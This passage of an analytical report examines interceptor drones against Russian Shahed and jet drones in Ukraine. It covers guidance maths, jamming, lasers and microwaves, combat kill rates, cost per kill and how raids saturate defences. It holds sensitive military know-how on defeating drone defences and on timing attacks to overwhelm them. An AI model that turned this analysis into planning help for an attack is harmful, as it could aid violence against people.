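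The third row uses the 220 mph speed of a newer Ukrainian interceptor, reported in *Ukraine's latest interceptor drone is already chasing Russia's fastest Shahed drones* (Udinmwen, 2026). In this example, the extra speed moves the meeting point by only about 600 metres. Saving 40 seconds before launch gains 2 km, and doubling the detection distance gains almost 7 km. A defender facing jet drones may therefore gain more from a radar placed further forward than from a somewhat faster interceptor. To catch this target after a miss, an interceptor would have to fly faster than 550 km/h.

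The example also favours the defender by ignoring the climb and assuming that the attacking drone flies straight towards the waiting interceptor. If the drone passes 10 km to one side, the interceptor may never reach it.

Requirements for interceptors have lagged behind these speeds. In April 2024 Brave1, the Ukrainian government's defence technology agency, held a competition for interceptor drones able to engage targets at up to 150 km/h and 1,500 metres, according to Defence24's *Race for the skies*. Defences also stop a smaller share of fast targets in combat. In one week of November 2026 Ukraine reported stopping 77% of jet-powered drones and 91% of the others, according to UA.News' *Ukrainian air defense forces shot down 83% of Russian drones*.

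### Pursuit

During the first part of the flight, the interceptor steers by information from the ground. Radar typically locates the target to within a few hundred metres, but the interceptor must get within a few metres of it. The last part of the flight therefore depends mainly on a cheap camera in the interceptor's nose (van Hamersveld, Smeur and Kriachko, 2026, *Autonomous fixed-wing interception using reinforcement learning*).

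Software looks for the target in each picture and draws a box around it. The position of the box gives the direction, and its width gives a rough distance if the target's real size is known. The camera in this study took pictures 1,280 pixels wide with a 60-degree field of view. At 500 metres, a Shahed with a 2.5-metre wingspan would be five or six pixels wide. An error in the assumed wingspan would cause the same percentage error in the estimated distance.

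The classic way to steer from these pictures is proportional navigation. Sailors know that if another ship stays on the same bearing while getting closer, the two will collide. Proportional navigation produces that situation on purpose. The line of sight is the imaginary line from interceptor to target, and whenever it rotates, the interceptor turns in proportion to the rotation:

*a* = *N* × *V* × *ω*

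Here *a* is the interceptor's sideways acceleration, *V* the speed at which the two machines approach each other, *ω* the rate at which the line of sight rotates, in radians per second, and *N* a constant, usually between 3 and 5. With *N* at 3, a closing speed of 465 km/h (129 metres per second) and a line of sight rotating at one degree per second, the interceptor must accelerate sideways at 6.8 metres per second squared, or about 0.7 g. When the line stops rotating, the required acceleration is zero, and the interceptor flies straight to the collision.

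van Hamersveld and colleagues replaced *V* with the interceptor's own speed, because a camera gives a poor estimate of closing speed, and found that an *N* of 2 worked best in their simulations. They compared this with pure pursuit, which simply keeps the nose pointed at the target. Pure pursuit makes the interceptor curve in behind the target, so it generally has to be the faster machine.

Proportional navigation is awkward for an aircraft with a fixed camera, though, because the interceptor must aim ahead of a moving target and can lose sight of it. If a Shahed crosses at right angles at 185 km/h and the interceptor flies at 280 km/h, the interceptor has to aim about 41 degrees ahead. A 60-degree camera covers only 30 degrees to each side of the nose, so the Shahed would be out of view. Designers can fit a wider lens, but then the target covers fewer pixels.

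The study focused on a third method, a neural network that received the filtered camera estimates and directly moved the aircraft's control surfaces and throttle. The team trained it in a simulator by reinforcement learning, in which software improves by trial and error. In simulation, it intercepted manoeuvring targets 78% of the time, compared with 62% for pure pursuit and 54% for proportional navigation. It did worse than both older methods against the fastest non-manoeuvring targets.

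Its success also depended heavily on the angle of approach. It succeeded in 83% of simulated chases from behind, but in only 58% of head-on approaches and 47% of those at 45 degrees. An interceptor slower than a jet drone cannot catch it from behind, so it would have to use one of the less successful approaches.

Small processing delays cause misses too. Ihor Yevchynets, technical director of the Ukrainian company DoD Solution, said in Delo.ua's *Дрони починають збивати "Шахеди" майже самостійно* that a lag of a few tens of milliseconds can be enough, because the drone moves several metres in that time. At 465 km/h, a drone travels almost 4 metres in 30 milliseconds, more than the wingspan of a Shahed.

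### Jamming

The last step is to stop the target, and jamming does this without physical contact. A jammer transmits on the frequencies that link a drone to its operator and drowns out the commands. The drone then follows its programmed response to a lost link, which may be to hover, fly home or go to a set location. A jammer can also block the satellite signals a drone uses to navigate, or send false ones (spoofing).

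Jamming is attractive to a defender partly because each shot costs only electricity. The Congressional Budget Office gives fixed jammers a range of 1 to 2 miles and handheld ones about 550 yards. A jammer that fills a whole frequency band with noise can affect every drone using that band at once. If it targets one drone's channel instead, it has to stay on that channel until the drone breaks off, and it can't deal with drones on other frequencies during that time.

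A fibre-optic drone unwinds a thin glass fibre as it flies, and its commands and video travel through the fibre as light instead of by radio. Radio jammers therefore have no effect on the link, and radio receivers can't detect the drone because it doesn't transmit. *Classification and detection of multiple UAVs using rational Gaussian wavelet neural networks* (2026) lists both fibre-controlled and autonomous drones as machines that radio analysis cannot identify. But the fibre adds weight, limits the range and can snag or break.

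Onboard autonomy also defeats jamming, either from the moment of target lock or, if the drone finds its own target, for the whole flight. Spoofing may still send such a drone off course if it navigates by satellite, but not if it compares its camera's view with stored pictures of the ground. Kallenborn and Plichta warn that a spoofed drone may hit the defender's own side.

These drones are past the prototype stage. Dozens of Ukrainian units use one autonomous model, the Lupynis-10-TFL-1, according to NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026). Jamming is still useful against drones with radio links, but a defender also needs weapons that physically disable drones.

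### Physical ways of stopping a drone

The next table compares these weapons with jamming. The range for missiles and interceptor drones is the Congressional Budget Office's figure for systems made to stop small drones. The dollar prices come from Defence24, Antena 3 and Military Times' *Novel interceptor drones bend air-defense economics in Ukraine’s favor* (2026).

| Method | Range | Cost per shot | Targets at once |
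|---|---|---|---|
| Jamming | 0.5–3 km | Electricity | Many on one band, or one per channel |
| Nets | Under 100 m | Low | Usually one |
| Guns | Short | Low for plain bullets, higher for fuzed rounds | One per gun |
| Missiles | About 10 km; large ones much further | Over $1 million (NASAMS), over $3 million (Patriot) | One per missile |
| Interceptor drones | About 10 km | $1,000–5,000; up to $70,000 for fast models | One per interceptor |
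| Lasers | Short for mobile models | Electricity | One at a time |
| High-power microwaves | Up to 1 km | Under 10p of energy | Several if close together |

A net entangles a drone's propellers, and the drone drops near where it was caught. This makes nets fairly safe to use near people, but the drone may already be within reach of its target when the net catches it. Fixed mesh over a hangar needs no aiming, though a coordinated group of drones can break through it.

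Automation has improved guns. More than a dozen computer-aimed turrets now stand near Kyiv. In NV's *How Ukrainian AI-guided robotic turrets down Russian jet drones with shrapnel clouds* (2026), Anatoliy Khrapchynskyi, an air force reserve officer who works in the defence industry, said that they destroy jet drones on their final approach by filling the air ahead with fragments. *Ukraine’s New AI-Powered Turret—Sky Sentinel—Is Already Shooting Down Russia’s Fastest Drones*, from the Ukrainian government outlet UNITED24 Media, makes a similar claim for one model. Both claims come from interested parties rather than independent tests, but a turret does suit the six-second problem because it needs no launch or pursuit. However, its range is short, and bullets that miss fall back to the ground.

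Missiles are the surest way to reach a fast or distant drone, but their main drawback is price. Interceptor drones have a similar range to the smaller missiles and cost much less. An interceptor that rams its target is safer over a town than one carrying an explosive charge, but it fails if it misses by half a metre, a distance at which a charge may still stop the target.

A laser must hold its beam on one spot on a drone until the heat makes something fail, which takes several seconds according to Kallenborn and Plichta and tens of seconds according to the Congressional Budget Office. If a laser has a range of 3 km and needs 20 seconds per drone, it can destroy two Shaheds before a third arrives, because a Shahed takes 58 seconds to cross that distance. A drone flying at 550 km/h crosses it in just under 20 seconds, so the laser cannot destroy even one in time. If the laser needed only 5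 seconds per drone, it could destroy eleven Shaheds or three of the faster drones.

Lasers also need a large power supply. A 50-kilowatt laser draws about 150 kilowatts, which favours fixed sites with a grid connection. Evidence from use is limited. Inside Unmanned Systems' *2025 Proved the Case for Drone Defense* says that no laser or microwave weapon had entered regular service. In July 2026 the Congressional Budget Office still described American models as in development, although Israel had recently said it had an operational system.

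High-power microwaves damage electronics, so they work against a drone whether or not it has a radio link. Their beam is wider than a laser's and can hit several drones at once, but its range is shorter. Britain has published the most encouraging results. DroneXL's *UK’s RapidDestroyer Microwave Weapon Neutralizes Drone Swarms, Signals Shift in Counter-UAV Tech* (2025) reports that in trials in Wales, the RapidDestroyer weapon defeated two swarms of eight drones each, and more than 100 drones over all the tests. According to CBS News, the British government called the trials the army's largest exercise against drone swarms so far.

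The weapon has a range of 1 km and costs less than 10p per shot, according to *British Army test radiofrequency weapon on drones for the first time*, a page by Defence Equipment & Support, the Ministry of Defence's buying agency. The 10p covers only the energy, and the weapon itself costs far more. The short range also leaves little time to respond, since a Shahed covers the last kilometre in 19 seconds and a drone at 550 km/h covers it in less than seven. But the weapon can stop eight drones together, while nearly every other method has to stop them one at a time. Inside Unmanned Systems quotes a CNAS warning that defences that counter drones "one by one" will eventually run out of interceptors or fail to re-aim in time. Microwave weapons look most useful as the last layer of defence around a single important site, behind interceptors with a longer range.

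### How much of the sequence is automatic

Computers already do most of the detection and tracking. Pursuit is harder to automate, and manufacturers' claims about it go well beyond the published test results.

van Hamersveld and colleagues, whose work at Delft University of Technology was published in October 2026, say that people still fly most interceptors by hand in the final phase. Their own flights show why. They started with imaginary targets that a computer drew into the camera picture, so that they could test the steering separately from the recognition. The interceptor passed through a stationary imaginary target in five of six attempts. Against a moving one it came within 3 metres in four of eight.

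They then flew against a real fixed-wing drone travelling at roughly 54 km/h, whose pilot tried to dodge. Three of six engagements succeeded. In one of the failures, the recognition software picked out a bird or another aircraft, and the human operators accepted it as the target. The interceptor kept flying towards the estimated position after the detection faded.

Even in the successful attempts, both pilots took over at the last moment to avoid a crash. Estimates from the video put the interceptor about 3, 6 and 8 metres from the target. The images may not show the closest point, but 6 and 8 metres are well outside the 3 metres that counted as an interception in training. A person had also aimed the interceptor at the target and confirmed the detection before switching on the network.

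Other recent experiments were slower or shorter in range. In *ISB-NMPC* (2026), a camera-guided quadcopter reached 61 km/h against a nearly stationary target, and in tests with a moving target, the target travelled at about 18 km/h. *Planar-Sector LOS Guidance for Interception of Agile Targets with Lifting-Wing Quadcopters* (2026) reports outdoor interceptions of unpredictable targets at up to 138 metres. These experiments show that a small aircraft with a cheap camera can guide itself to another. They provide little evidence of how it would perform against a Shahed flying at night and in bad weather, at three to ten times the speed of their moving targets.

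The companies have a considerable advantage over the researchers because they have tested against real Shaheds, but they publish much less about their failures. Delo.ua reports that F-Drones claims its interceptor can fly to a target alone from up to 2 km away once an operator presses a button. It also reports that SkyFall claims a lock-on range of up to 500 metres and says a narrower lens extends detection to 800 metres. In an image like the Delft camera's, a Shahed 2 km away would be little more than one pixel wide, so F-Drones' claim implies a much narrower lens or a thermal camera that detects the hot engine.

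The strongest claim comes from Ukraine's defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov. He said a new system automates 95% of the interception process, from launch to the destruction of a Shahed, and had passed combat tests in the Kharkiv region. According to Censor.NET's *Ukrainian interceptor drones are already autonomously shooting down Shaheds*, the operator watches the targets on a screen, selects one and orders the strike. The system then guides the interceptor, recognises the Shahed and locks on. Главком's *NYT*, a summary of New York Times reporting, names the developer as MaXon, a start-up.

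The 95% could be a share of the steps or of the flight time, but it is not a success rate. If the system works as Fedorov described, it automates much more than target lock does. In the earlier example, the interceptor flew for 131 seconds before meeting the Shahed. In a head-on approach, software would steer for the last 4 seconds if it locked on at 500 metres, or the last 15 if it locked on at 2 km. A human or a ground computer has to manage everything before the lock.

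A sergeant in a Ukrainian anti-aircraft drone platoon, call sign Pegasus, told the Ukrainian press that the main difficulty is getting the interceptor to the right area and finding the target, both of which must happen before the automatic mode can start. He agreed that computer vision notices small targets faster than people do, but said its performance still depends heavily on the weather.

SkyFall's interceptors made only dozens of AI-assisted hits between November 2025 and June 2026, out of thousands of interceptions in total, according to company figures reported in Varenikova's *Ucrania usa la IA para derribar drones de Rusia*. The company trained its software on more than 10,000 videos of earlier interceptions. During a demonstration against a replica Shahed, the software spotted the target before the pilot did and locked on once the interceptor was close enough, so the pilot only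 had to confirm the attack.

Automatic terminal guidance seems to work in combat on some interceptors, in decent conditions, after people have chosen the target and usually flown the interceptor most of the way to it. MaXon's system may go further. No published independent test yet shows a machine performing the whole sequence against a target flying at the speed of a Shahed.

SkyFall is developing a system that would launch interceptors automatically when radar detects a threat. This would save part of the minute that now passes before launch and let one operator supervise several interceptions at once. The company says it can build up to 50,000 interceptors a month and that finding enough trained pilots is harder than building the interceptors.

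## What interceptor drones have achieved in war

Ukraine turned to interceptor drones because Russia was launching Shaheds faster than Ukraine's allies could supply missiles to shoot them down. Russia first imported Shaheds from Iran in 2022, then mass-produced its own version at Yelabuga in Tatarstan. The number launched rose steeply from the summer of 2024. According to a researcher interviewed for the Kyiv Independent's *As Russia turns to jet-powered drones, Ukraine scrambles for new interceptor tech* (2026), the Ukrainian air force's monthly count rose from about 400 drones to 2,500, and then to nearly 7,500 in May 2026.

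By mid-2025 waves of Russian Shahed drones were overwhelming Ukrainian defences built around missiles. Military Times cites an estimate by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, that a Shahed costs Russia as little as $35,000. A Patriot missile costs about 85 times as much. Ukrainian firms therefore adapted cheap hobby drones to intercept Shaheds. One of the best known, Wild Hornets' Sting, reportedly exceeds 300 km/h and can reach targets about 25 km away.

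Livingstone (2026), in *NATO nations size up an interceptor-drone bazaar where low price is everything*, recounts that Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, set out to build attack drones in Ukraine until his Ukrainian hosts convinced him that interceptors were a better investment. Ukrainian forces began using Merops, his American company's interceptor, in June 2024.

Production then grew quickly. Ukraine's National Security and Defence Council said factories built 100,000 interceptors in 2025. The defence ministry said front-line units received more than 1,500 a day in December and January, up from about 1,000 a day before that. President Volodymyr Zelensky put the price at $3,000 to $5,000 each. At that price, the interceptors built in 2025 cost roughly $300–500 million, about as much as 100 to 170 Patriot missiles.

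The official figures for 2026 are less specific. In October the ministry said deliveries of all kinds of drone were almost 3.7 times those of the same period in 2025, according to the Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine's drone production jumps 370% in 2026, says defense ministry* (2026). If units had kept receiving 1,500 interceptors a day, they would have received more than 450,000 between January and October. SkyFall's claimed capacity of 50,000 a month makes that plausible. Reported prices are lower than those Zelensky gave. The Kyiv Independent gave about $2,300 for a Sting in August, and Reuters' *Ukraine races to counter Russia's jet-powered drone attacks* said in September that interceptors for ordinary Shaheds typically cost less than $2,000.

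The armed forces also needed crews and a way to direct them. In March they expanded their command for uncrewed air defence to cover all "small air defence", including training. By the start of June interceptor crews were working in three successive belts, and the army was forming a fourth to cover two more regions. Ukraine had more than a thousand trained crews by September.

### How many drones they bring down

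In early 2026 Ukraine's air force credited interceptor drones with a third of the aerial targets destroyed over the country. General Oleksandr Syrskyi, the commander-in-chief, said they accounted for more than 70% of the Shaheds brought down over Kyiv in February. Nationwide, they destroyed more than 1,500 drones that month and more than 2,300 in March. In May they destroyed more than 3,500, and Syrskyi said interceptors now accounted for most of the Shaheds and other attack weapons Ukraine stopped, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *Interceptor drones already destroying majority of Russian air attack weapons*.

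That claim is only just consistent with the other numbers. Russia launched about 7,500 long-range drones in May by the air force's count, or 8,100 according to *How the battle for Ukraine's skies changed in 2026* (2026). At an interception rate of 90–95%, Ukraine stopped between 6,750 and 7,700 of them. The 3,500 drones that interceptors destroyed would be 45–52% of that total if all of them were long-range, but some were probably reconnaissance drones, because Syrskyi's total covers "various types".

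His figures for June are clearer. Ukraine destroyed nearly 5,000 Shahed-type drones, and crews in the first belt accounted for 55% of them, according to Інше ТВ's *За місяць ЗСУ знищили близько 5 тис. дронів типу Shahed* (2026). Crews further back would add to that share. Around Kyiv, interceptors brought down more than 500 of the roughly 600 aerial targets that the defenders stopped. The other new methods contributed much less. Helicopters destroyed 338 targets in June, and automated gun turrets destroyed 26.

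By late spring, interceptor drones had become Ukraine's main weapon against the ordinary Shahed. The overall interception rate peaked at about 95%, compared with around 90% in March. Since June, the interceptors' share of kills has probably fallen because Russia switched to faster drones that most interceptors cannot catch.

All of these figures come from Ukraine, which has reasons to exaggerate, since good results raise morale and help it to offer its drone expertise to allies. Even an honest count is difficult at night. ABC News' *Drones outpace Ukrainian defenses as manufacturers race to build new interceptors* (2026), an Associated Press report, describes an explosion near Kyiv that official channels attributed to a Russian drone and witnesses to a Ukrainian air-defence rocket. But Ukrainian leaders have also published embarrassing figures. In September Zelensky announced that defenders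 were stopping only 57% of jet-powered drones and called this "much less than necessary".

The definitions also make the published rates hard to interpret. The General Staff counts drones that defenders "shot down or suppressed", which includes those diverted by jamming, and its weekly totals include unarmed decoys. Suppose Russia sends 100 drones, including 33 decoys, and Ukraine stops 90. The published rate would be 90% regardless of which drones got through. If all the decoys were among the 90, the defenders stopped only 57 of the 67 armed drones, or 85%. If the ten that got through were all decoys, the defenders stopped every armed drone.

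### What a kill costs

Zelensky told Fox News in late 2025 that interceptors succeeded more than 60% of the time on average. Syrskyi's figures for February suggest a much lower rate of about 24%, with just over 1,500 drones destroyed in about 6,300 sorties. Online.ua's *Syrsky assessed the effectiveness of the AFU use of interceptor drones* says effectiveness doubled in March, but sorties and kills both rose by almost 55%, so the success rate hardly changed.

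The two rates may measure different things. Many sorties end before the interceptor gets near its target, because radar loses the target, the interceptor's battery runs down or another crew reaches the target first. If Zelensky's 60% covers only interceptors that reached a target, about 2,500 of February's sorties did so and 1,500 succeeded. The 60% could also be the share of targets stopped after repeated attempts. With a 24% chance each time, three independent attempts would stop a target 56% of the time, and four would stop it 66% of the time. Zelensky may also have been quoting results from better weather or better units.

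The explanation about sorties that never reach a target fits best with what crews describe. An officer with the call sign Phoenix, who commands drone operations in Lazar's Group, a National Guard formation, told Military Times that his pilots most needed better radar. He said that they mostly flew by hand because AI features sometimes "just aren't working". The 24% therefore measures how human pilots perform with imperfect radar, and is poor evidence of how an autonomous interceptor would do.

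Syrskyi's count of sorties is also surprisingly low. At 1,500 a day, units would have received about 42,000 interceptors in February, nearly seven times the number of sorties he reported. Some presumably went into stock or training, and his total may leave out flights by front-line units that hunt reconnaissance drones. If so, nobody outside the armed forces knows the true ratio.

The cost of a kill depends on what happens to the interceptors that miss. The table uses the February ratio and three reported prices.

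| Assumption | Interceptors used per kill | At $2,300 each | At $3,000 each | At $5,000 each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every sortie uses up its interceptor | 4.2 | $9,700 | $12,600 | $21,000 |
| Crews lose only the interceptors that reach a target, and 60% of those succeed | 1.7 | $3,800 | $5,000 | $8,300 |

Even on the worst assumption, the interceptors used against a Shahed cost Ukraine less than the $35,000 Russia spends on the drone. The table leaves out radars, vehicles, crews and training, which Ukraine has to pay for even on nights without an attack.

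The bigger problem is that many of the drones destroyed were not Shaheds. Near the front, Russia uses the Lancet, which may cost up to $68,000, and the Molniya, a much simpler attack drone that cost about $1,500 in May 2026, according to Serhii Beskrestnov, a Ukrainian radio expert. Libertad Digital's *Ucrania dispara su eficiencia en defensa aérea* (2026) reports the General Staff's claim that Ukraine stopped 7,225 of the 7,947 Lancets and Molniyas launched in the week to 4 November, or 91%. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ukrainian air defense intercepted more than 4,700 air targets in September* (2026) reports only 719 Lancets destroyed in all of September, so nearly all of the 7,225 must have been Molniyas. The General Staff did not break the total down by method, so the number destroyed by interceptor drones is unknown.

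A kill that costs $12,600 is much cheaper than a Lancet but eight times the price of a Molniya. If half of February's kills had been Shaheds and half Molniyas, the average drone destroyed would have cost Russia about $18,000. Ukraine could have spent more than that on each kill if it paid $5,000 per interceptor and lost every one it launched. The real mix is unknown, so February's figures do not prove that interception is always cheaper than attack. Paying more than the price of a Molniya to stop one can still make sense when it is heading for an ambulance or a crew of soldiers.

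### The war with Iran

The United States learned the same lesson about missiles in 2026, at much greater expense. In late February Iran began launching Shaheds at American positions in the Middle East, and US forces fired hundreds of Patriots at them. Even two hundred would have cost more than $600 million. Livingstone reports that in the first two months Iranian Shaheds and other uncrewed craft caused hundreds of American casualties and billions of dollars of damage. Ukraine sent interceptors and specialists to help protect US bases.

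Dan Driscoll, the US army secretary, told Congress on 16 April that the army had bought 13,000 Merops interceptors in eight days after the Iranian launches began. At $15,000 each, they cost $195 million, about the price of 65 Patriot missiles. Driscoll said of the price difference between interceptor and target, "We will make that trade all day long," and confirmed that Merops had brought down Iranian Shaheds.

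Whether the trade is as good as he suggested depends on how often Merops hits. A $15,000 interceptor breaks even against a $35,000 Shahed if it succeeds 43% of the time. If Merops needed 4.2 launches per kill, as Ukraine's interceptors did in February, each kill would cost $63,000, which is almost twice the price of the Shahed but less than a fortieth of the cost of firing one Patriot. For an army that had been using Patriots, Merops is a large saving at almost any plausible success rate. The size of the order is evidence that the army badly wanted a cheaper weapon, but not that Merops performs well against a heavy raid.

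On NATO's eastern flank, Poland and Romania have also deployed Merops, and Lithuania bought 48 in April without competitive bidding. The Gulf fighting also hurt Ukraine, because Patriots fired at Shaheds were no longer available against ballistic missiles, which interceptor drones cannot stop. In late November Zelensky complained that Washington was giving more help to the Middle East and said the shortage of Patriot missiles "costs people their lives", according to UA.News' *Ukraine intercepts 70% of jet-powered drones* (2026).

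### Lights, missiles and decoys

Russia began trying to counter the interceptors before they had succeeded. In January 2026 Beskrestnov reported that some Shaheds carried rear-facing infrared spotlights to dazzle the cameras of interceptors chasing them. Others carried air-to-air missiles to shoot back. Neither seems to have made much difference overall, since monthly kills by interceptors more than doubled between February and May.

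Decoys have been more useful to Russia. By early 2026, foam-and-plywood models called Gerbera and Parody made up about a third of its mass attacks, according to the Ukrainian outlet Defence-UA. Decoys use up interceptors and occupy crews who could otherwise chase real threats. Wasting an interceptor is far less expensive than wasting a missile, but the crew still loses the time spent chasing the decoy.

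### Faster drones

Flying faster worked much better for Russia. It had flown a few jet-powered drones before June 2026, when it started using them in large numbers, and interceptor makers knew about them. Mukhina (2026), in *Combat shows speed alone can't catch Russia's jet-powered drones*, says that eight Ukrainian companies had claimed the previous winter to have interceptors ready for them. Ukraine's military invited the makers to a test in early July, and many of the new interceptors proved hard to control at speeds that sometimes exceeded 400 km/h. Some crashed into fields and forests, sources told Reuters.

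By September, Maksym Zhorin, deputy commander of a Ukrainian army corps, was writing that "we don't even know what to do about them". *A war of drones* (Harasym, Kelm and Holovinskyi, 2026) blames Ukraine's political and military leaders for failing to see the change coming.

The next table shows how many jet drones Russia launched and what share Ukraine stopped by all means, including aircraft, missiles, guns and jamming.

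| Period in 2026 | Jet drones launched | Jet drones stopped | Slower drones stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| June | 350–450 | – | – |
| July | About 1,500 | – | – |
| August | About 2,850 | About 51% | – |
| Late September | – | 57% | – |
| October | About 3,900 | 66% | 89% |
| 22–28 November | 1,126 in one week | 77% | 91% |

The figures for June to August come from Harasym and colleagues and from military data that Reuters saw, which covers drones flying at 240–500 km/h. The August rate is calculated by dividing the 1,460 jet Shaheds that the air force said it destroyed (Interfax-Ukraine, *Ukraine intercepts 4,600 aerial targets in August*, 2026) by the Reuters figure for launches. The two counts may not cover exactly the same drones.

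UA.News' *Defense forces shot down more than 4,800 Russian drones in October 2026* (2026) gives the General Staff's October total of 4,859 Shaheds destroyed out of 6,473, or 75%. Rates of 89% for ordinary drones and 66% for jet drones average out at 75% only if about three-fifths of the drones were jet-powered, which is how the table arrives at 3,900 jet drones. The November figures are from UNN's *The General Staff reported how many Russian aerial targets were shot down*. In June Syrskyi said Russia planned to make half of its attack drones jet-powered, a goal it had apparently passed within five months.

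For people on the ground, the change was worse than the number of launches suggests. In May, Ukraine stopped 90–95% of the drones, and between 400 and 800 got through. In October, Russia launched fewer drones, but about 1,600 got through. In the last full week of November, jet drones made up a little under three-fifths of launches but more than three-quarters of the drones that Ukraine failed to stop.

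Jet drones had other advantages besides speed. Yuriy Cherevashenko, a deputy commander of the air force, said an operator can change a jet drone's route and height in flight, whereas an ordinary Shahed usually flies to coordinates entered before launch. Many jet drones also use a 16-channel antenna that makes false satellite signals much less effective against them. Borys Dolyna, who commands an interceptor company, said his crews could sometimes hit certain models when the drones slowed to manoeuvre, but that Russia was already fitting equipment that detects an approaching object and automatically speeds up the drone.

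### Ukraine's reply

Ukraine first responded to jet drones with whatever it already had that was fast enough. On 27 October the General Staff said that fighter aircraft played a significant part in stopping them, according to the Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine intercepting more Russian Geran-4 jet-powered drones, General Staff says*. An air-to-air missile costs about $1 million, and dwindling stocks have increasingly forced pilots to use cannon instead, which risks flying them into the drone's debris. About half of Ukraine's F-16s were in Europe for maintenance at the start of October.

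Defenders have stopped as many as 85% of Russian jet drones in some attacks, but fog, heavier raids and missile shortages lower the rate, according to UA.News' *Ukraine's Air Defense Forces Shoot Down 60–80% of Russian Jet Drones*. An air force spokesman said fog makes things harder for the Russians too.

Faster interceptors came next. Katola reported on 22 September that a new version of the Sting, the Sting S, had shot down its first jet drones and was moving towards mass production. Even an interceptor slower than its target can attempt a head-on interception. Cherevashenko said the same month that crews had made some successfully, both by hand and with automatic guidance, though the method needed more work before wide use. Ukraine was also testing small guided missiles that he said would cost much less than the drones they were meant to hit.

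By late October some of the new interceptors had brought down "dozens" of jet drones. Ukraine was stopping about 2,600 jet drones a month by then, so the new models can have accounted for only a small part of the improvement. Analysts at the Institute for the Study of War, a Washington research group, consider interceptor drones particularly effective against jet drones but warn that Ukraine needs far more cheap, fast ones.

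Many of the faster interceptors rely on Starshield, so its disruption between 14 and 24 October provides a rough test of how much they contribute. Antena 3 reports the institute's finding that Ukraine's interception rate fell from 77% to about 74% during that period. Those percentages appear to cover all drones, since the General Staff's figure for all Shaheds in October was 75%. If fast interceptors had been shooting down most of the jet drones, the rate should have fallen by more than three percentage points. Perhaps only some units lost their connection, or crews found other ways to fly. More likely, aircraft, guns and missiles were still making most of the interceptions.

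The main difficulty now is having enough interceptors. The Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine aims to produce up to 400 interceptor drones* reports that Zelensky said in early October that there would be about 400 units of one new model by the end of the month, and that four other models were still in testing. At February's ratio of sorties to kills, 400 interceptors would bring down fewer than 100 drones. Even with a 60% success rate, they would bring down 240, about a fifth of the jet drones Russia launched in one week of November. Manufacturers told the Associated Press that building enough of the new interceptors and training their pilots could take up to six months.

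One reason for the delay is that Ukraine imports most of the engines it needs for fast interceptors and makes too few itself. Zelensky also blamed a shortage of money. Both sides know how to build small jet aircraft, but Ukrainian defence intelligence estimates that Russia already makes about 3,000 jet drones a month. In NV's *Mass-producing affordable drone interceptors is Ukraine's next major hurdle* (2026), Serhiy Rakhmanin, a member of the Ukrainian parliament's defence committee, said that jet drones reach up to 650 km/h and that engineers can design interceptors to match them, but that producing these cheaply in large numbers is much harder.

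Foreign suppliers may help a little. Vivdych (2026), in *Planned capacity of 12,000 interceptors a year, under 100 seconds to target*, describes an American company whose fastest interceptor cruises at 540 km/h. The company plans to make 1,000 interceptors a month, a third of Russia's estimated monthly production of jet drones.

Price may matter as much as speed. Fast interceptors cost an estimated $20,000 to $70,000, at least four times as much as the older kind. The Ukrainian company F-Drones is still developing its jet-powered F-Jet 80, which it hopes to sell for about $7,000 and says has already intercepted several Russian drones. At that price, Ukraine could afford to send several at each target, which it could not do for long at $70,000 each.

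### How long each advantage lasted

Ukraine was using cheap interceptors on a large scale by the winter of 2025–26, and they gave the defence its best results in May. Russian jet drones ended this period of success after about half a year and kept a clear advantage over the defences through August and September. That advantage then began to shrink. By the end of November Ukraine was stopping 77% of jet drones, still 14 percentage points fewer than of the slower ones. Samuel Bendett of the Center for a New American Security had predicted in September that fast, cheap interceptors would eventually erode Russia's advantage, but aircraft and guns have probably done more to reduce it so far.

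Both sides' earlier weapons remain useful. Ukraine still stops about nine in ten ordinary Shaheds, and Russia still launches hundreds of them a week, so Ukraine must keep its older interceptors and crews in place while it builds new ones. Russia can return to the cheaper drone whenever that defence weakens.

The interceptors' best results have all come against the ordinary Shahed, a fairly easy target that flies slowly towards a fixed point and seldom reacts to a pursuer. Jet drones that change course or accelerate are closer to what a capable attacker would send. Older interceptors do badly against them, and newer ones have only a short record. Human pilots also flew most of the interceptor missions. People with cheap machines have shown that they can stop thousands of predictable drones a month, but there has not yet been a large-scale contest in which software controls the machines on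 both sides.

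## Cost, numbers and saturation in a single attack

A defence that stops most of the drones in one raid can do far worse against a raid twice the size, because the defenders may run out of interceptors, crews or time.

### How many drones get through

Suppose each interceptor has a probability *p* of destroying its target, so it misses with a probability of 1 − *p*. If the defenders send a second interceptor at the same drone, and the two attempts are independent, both miss with a probability of (1 − *p*)². With *n* shots at each of *A* attacking drones, the average leakage is:

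*leakage* = *A* × (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If 100 drones attack and each shot has a 0.6 probability of a kill, the success rate Zelensky claimed for Ukraine's interceptors, then with two shots at each drone an average of 100 × 0.4², or 16, get through. Luck alone could easily make it 10 or 22. A third shot at each drone would reduce the average to about 6 and a fourth to about 3, so each round of shots stops fewer drones than the one before.

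Defenders need fewer interceptors if they can see the result of the first shot before firing a second. Against 100 drones, sending two interceptors at each from the start takes 200. If the first shots leave 40 drones flying and defenders send a second interceptor only at those, they need 140. Waiting for the result takes time, though, and a jet drone may be too fast for that.

With only 120 interceptors ready, the defenders send 100 and destroy 60 drones, then send the other 20 at survivors and destroy 12 more. The remaining 28 get through. If the defenders had no time to see the first results, they would have to choose in advance which 20 drones to shoot at twice, and about 35 drones in all would get through. If 120 crews each picked a target at random without coordinating, some drones would be targeted several times and others not at all, and about 49 would get through.

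If the attack doubles to 200 drones, the 120 interceptors still destroy 72, and 128 get through, more than four times as many as in the smaller attack. The defence is saturated, meaning that it is already stopping as many drones as it can, so every extra one gets through. With enough interceptors for two shots at each of the 200 drones, it would let through only 32.

An attack can also saturate a defence that still has interceptors left. Suppose 40 crews share the 120 interceptors and each attempt takes a crew four minutes. If the 100 drones come within reach over twelve minutes, each crew can make three attempts, which uses all the interceptors. If the drones all arrive within four minutes, each crew has time for only one attempt. The defenders destroy 24 drones, and the other 76 get through while 80 interceptors remain unused.

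Spreading interceptors across distant sites divides the stock in the same way. If the 120 interceptors are split evenly among four sites too far apart to help one another, and all 100 drones attack one site, the 30 interceptors there destroy 18 drones and 82 get through. An attacker can therefore saturate one site's defence with a raid that the defenders could have handled much better with all their interceptors within reach.

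### When shots fail together

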